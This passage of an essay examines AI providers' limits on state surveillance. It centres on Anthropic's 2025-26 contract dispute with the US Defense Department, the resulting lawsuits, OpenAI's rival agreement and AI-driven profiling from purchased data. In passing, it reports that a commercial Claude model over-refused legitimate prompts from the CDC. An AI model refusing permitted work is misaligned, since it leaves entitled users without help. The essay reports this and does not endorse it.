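A rule against disclosing private details would not have stopped most of this. The Uyghur proposal named nobody and contained no private facts, yet the system it described could have harmed thousands of people. The danger was evident from its stated purpose. An assistant should refuse to write such a proposal, just as a catch-all clause would require a seller who knew of a harmful end-use to get a licence. Refusing won't stop an official who can write the proposal unaided, but the request gives the provider a reason to examine the account, and a user who pastes in reports on a covert operation has supplied much of the evidence.

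OpenAI presents its bans as protection against authoritarian regimes. A harder case arose in early 2026, when the US government, a paying customer, wanted a provider to drop its limit on surveillance.

### What Anthropic's contract ruled out

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military work were looser than those for the public. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

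Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the surveillance ban. It couldn't see the department's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model the department was already running. The government version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The company therefore had far less control over how the Pentagon used Claude than over how a member of the public used it on the company's website.

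Anthropic had a good reason to give government users a different model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. This was over-refusal, because Anthropic could check the agency's identity and purpose. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to adapt the model to the agency's mission.

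### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions on Claude with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but not the two prohibitions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the department that AI allows new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

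The department argued that the law already set the limits and that a supplier should not add others. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also accused Anthropic of wanting an "approval role" in operations. He said the company's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call Anthropic in real time to request an exception. If that is right, the department had a fair practical objection, because an officer in an emergency shouldn't have to wait for a company to respond. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage restrictions.

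On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that might let an adversary sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February and pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

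The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" that was trying to dictate how the military fights. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal letter that followed was narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Defense Department contracts.

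### When bought data becomes surveillance

The dispute over surveillance was largely about aggregation. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) noted that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine these scattered, individually harmless records into a picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale". In *Reporters Committee*, the Supreme Court used similar reasoning to keep a government summary of public records from a journalist. Amodei applied it to a government that wants to compile the summary itself.

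The opposing view is that combining lawful data is lawful, and that a contract shouldn't forbid what Congress allows. Investigators have always combined public facts. Reporters identified the officer in Minneapolis by matching a politician's speech with a court filing, and hardly anyone would call that surveillance. Brokers also sell much of the same data to private buyers, so a ban could leave the army knowing less about a person than an advertiser does.

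This view's main weakness is that it considers each record separately. A year of location data shows where someone sleeps, worships and sees a doctor, which is roughly what a detective would learn by following them for a year. Until recently, the cost of detectives limited how many people an agency could follow. AI removes much of that cost. At the 59 cents per profile that Du and colleagues reported, profiling 250 million adults would cost about $150 million, less than the maximum value of Anthropic's agreement. Doing the same work by hand, at an hour per profile, would take 125,000 people a year. The comparison is rough because many adults post little and government data would cost a different amount to process. But the law on buying data dates from a time when nobody could afford to profile everyone.

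Profiling everyone also produces many false suspects, as any search for a few rare people does. If a model wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 of those 250 million adults as a possible attacker, the agency would have some grounds to look more closely at 250,000 people who had done nothing.

Courts and legislators can settle whether the law should call this surveillance, but the effect on the people profiled is the same either way. A more practical distinction for a provider is whether a search starts with a suspect or with everyone. An agency that suspects a man of planning a bombing may need an assistant to sort through his lawfully obtained records. If the agency instead gives the assistant a whole city's records to see who looks suspicious, it has no prior reason to examine most of the people in them. Some cases fall in between, such as a search of the phones that were near a bombing. Amodei's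 statement doesn't define "mass" surveillance, so it isn't clear how Anthropic would treat such cases.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to Huamani (2026) in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Google and xAI also had Pentagon contracts, according to Fortune (2026).

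OpenAI published part of the wording and revised it within days. The first version allowed all lawful purposes and ruled out only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. The revision it announced in early March 2026 prohibited intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberately tracking or monitoring them with personal data bought from commercial sellers.

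On paper, the revised wording addresses Amodei's main example more directly than Anthropic's own phrase did. But it covers only intentional surveillance, so it may not apply if the model collects more than its user intended, which was one of Amodei's concerns. It also refers to existing law, so government lawyers may read the ban as permitting whatever they think the law permits. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the deal's "safety layer" "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract.

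It is unclear why the department accepted this from OpenAI after refusing Anthropic's prohibition. One explanation is that OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" as the starting point and presented its limits as consistent with the law, so the department didn't have to concede that a supplier could forbid legal uses. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Amodei said the terms offered to Anthropic did not include its exceptions "in any meaningful way". Another explanation is that the department was angry with Anthropic for arguing in public, and a federal judge later concluded much the same.

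### Two courts, two results

The government had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. By August it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued only that it couldn't trust the company. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei "I think we are very close here" on 4 March, a day after the formal decision to label Anthropic a risk. MeriTalk reported that her ruling permanently blocked the designation but still let the department lawfully choose another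 supplier.

The second case concerned a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude, a decision that Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described as a victory for the president. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing in May, two of the judges had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the exclusion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

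On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Unless the court grants the rehearing, the government can keep Claude out of the department's systems under the 2018 law.

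Both cases are about how the government treated a supplier, so even a final ruling may not settle whether an agency is allowed to use AI to combine purchased data about millions of people.

### Face recognition in Minnesota

Immigration officers can identify strangers without a general-purpose assistant. During operations in Minnesota in early 2026, they used Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares someone's face with government photographs and returns details such as a name and birth date. According to 404 Media's reporting on internal documents, people can't decline a scan, and the government keeps the pictures for 15 years, including citizens' pictures. A woman who had been observing the officers said in a court filing that one of them addressed her by name and told her he had face recognition. Many of the officers wore masks, and their department refused to name the one who killed Renee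 Good.

An assistant that refuses to identify people from their faces therefore does little to restrain these officers, and it doesn't deprive them of anything they need for lawful work. The assistant's response could matter more once the app has given them a name. An officer could then ask it to profile an observer by collecting their posts, friends, employer and usual routes, as Clearview's InquiryIQ prototype is meant to do for investigators.

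A tool built for one purpose is easier to oversee. A court can ask who may use Mobile Fortify, which photographs it searches and how often it is wrong. These questions are harder to ask about an assistant that the same office uses to draft memos and summarise regulations, because the searches for people are mixed in with other work. An agency that uses a general-purpose model for investigations should keep a separate record of its searches for people that a judge or inspector can examine.

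### Whether a state deserves more trust

A government agency can give a provider much better evidence for its request than an ordinary user can. A detective looking for a kidnapped child may have a judge's order naming the suspect and the records to be searched. The provider can confirm that the agency exists and the order is real. The judge, who is independent of the agency, has already considered the reason for the search, and a defendant may be able to challenge the search later. No user of an open chat can prove as much, so a verified agency with such an order should get help that an assistant would refuse a stranger.

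Without such an order, the assistant has less reason to trust a government user. A stalker may ruin one person's life, but a state can arrest or deport thousands of people. It can also keep its methods secret, so those people may never learn why officers came to their door, and they can't contest a search they don't know about.

Knowing that a use is lawful doesn't help much either. The user who wanted a warning system for Uyghurs' travel may have been acting within Chinese law. The United States has stronger courts, but under a contract that allows "any lawful use", what the customer may do still changes whenever Congress amends the law or government lawyers reinterpret it. The UN Guiding Principles don't accept local law as an excuse, and the questions about foreign agencies in the State Department's 2020 guidance are just as useful when the agency is American.

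By the same standard, Anthropic's prohibition was too narrow. It protected Americans, while the contract allowed foreign intelligence work, which Amodei says the company supports. The organisers of the Mongolian petition were also foreigners to the user who asked about them. Every large state gathers foreign intelligence, and people usually have more to fear from the government that can arrest them. These are much stronger reasons to let an agency study a foreign army than to let it profile millions of ordinary people abroad, who can't vote against the government watching them and have little hope of suing it.

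### Whether a company should decide

Hegseth wrote that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. His rhetoric reflects a reasonable concern about democracy, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. If Anthropic can forbid a lawful use it considers dangerous, another company can forbid one for worse reasons, or quietly permit something that most people would abhor. The public also has little say in contracts that companies and agencies negotiate in private.

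But a limit in a contract isn't a veto. The department had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for about two years, and when it no longer wanted them, it could buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. "Veto" would be more accurate if only one company had a usable model, or if the military depended on Claude too heavily to replace it in time. Hegseth's remark that he had "many other vendors to choose from" suggests that neither was true.

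The existence of other suppliers also weakens the case for refusing, because the people whose data the agency wants may be no safer if a rival does the work. Refusing is still useful when each supplier has to state its limits, because the public can then scrutinise them, and agencies and legislators have to argue about them openly. OpenAI revised its wording within days of announcing its deal, which suggests that public scrutiny can change a contract.

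The government's response would have discouraged other companies from setting limits. Ordering every contractor to shun a company makes disagreement very expensive, whereas choosing another supplier is an ordinary commercial decision. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Trade associations told the court that their members were afraid of similar treatment. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, filed a brief supporting it in their personal capacities.

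A provider should decide what it will sell, a government should decide what it will buy, and a legislature should decide what surveillance is legal for everyone. Congress could require a warrant before an agency buys Americans' location records or combines them into profiles, which would make much of the contract dispute unnecessary. Until it does, a provider's refusal is a poor substitute for law but better than no limit. The provider should publish its terms, apply them to every government customer, and avoid any arrangement that requires officers to call it for permission during an operation.

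State surveillance ranks highest on the severity test because it can lead to prison, deportation or death, can reach a whole minority or population, and leaves people little chance of a remedy. On the licensing questions, a provider usually knows who a contract customer is, which it seldom does in a chat, but secrecy may hide what the system is used for, other agencies may receive the results, and the provider may be unable to check whether the customer obeys its conditions. Providers can't claim to be unaware of such requests, because OpenAI's own reports describe what state users have asked for. In an open chat, a general-purpose assistant should therefore treat someone who claims to be an official like any other stranger, and refuse to profile a government's critics or design systems that single people out by ethnicity, religion or politics. Under a contract, a provider can help a verified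 agency investigate particular suspects if the agency has independent legal approval, but it should refuse to profile whole populations in any country and should require records of searches that an outside body can inspect.
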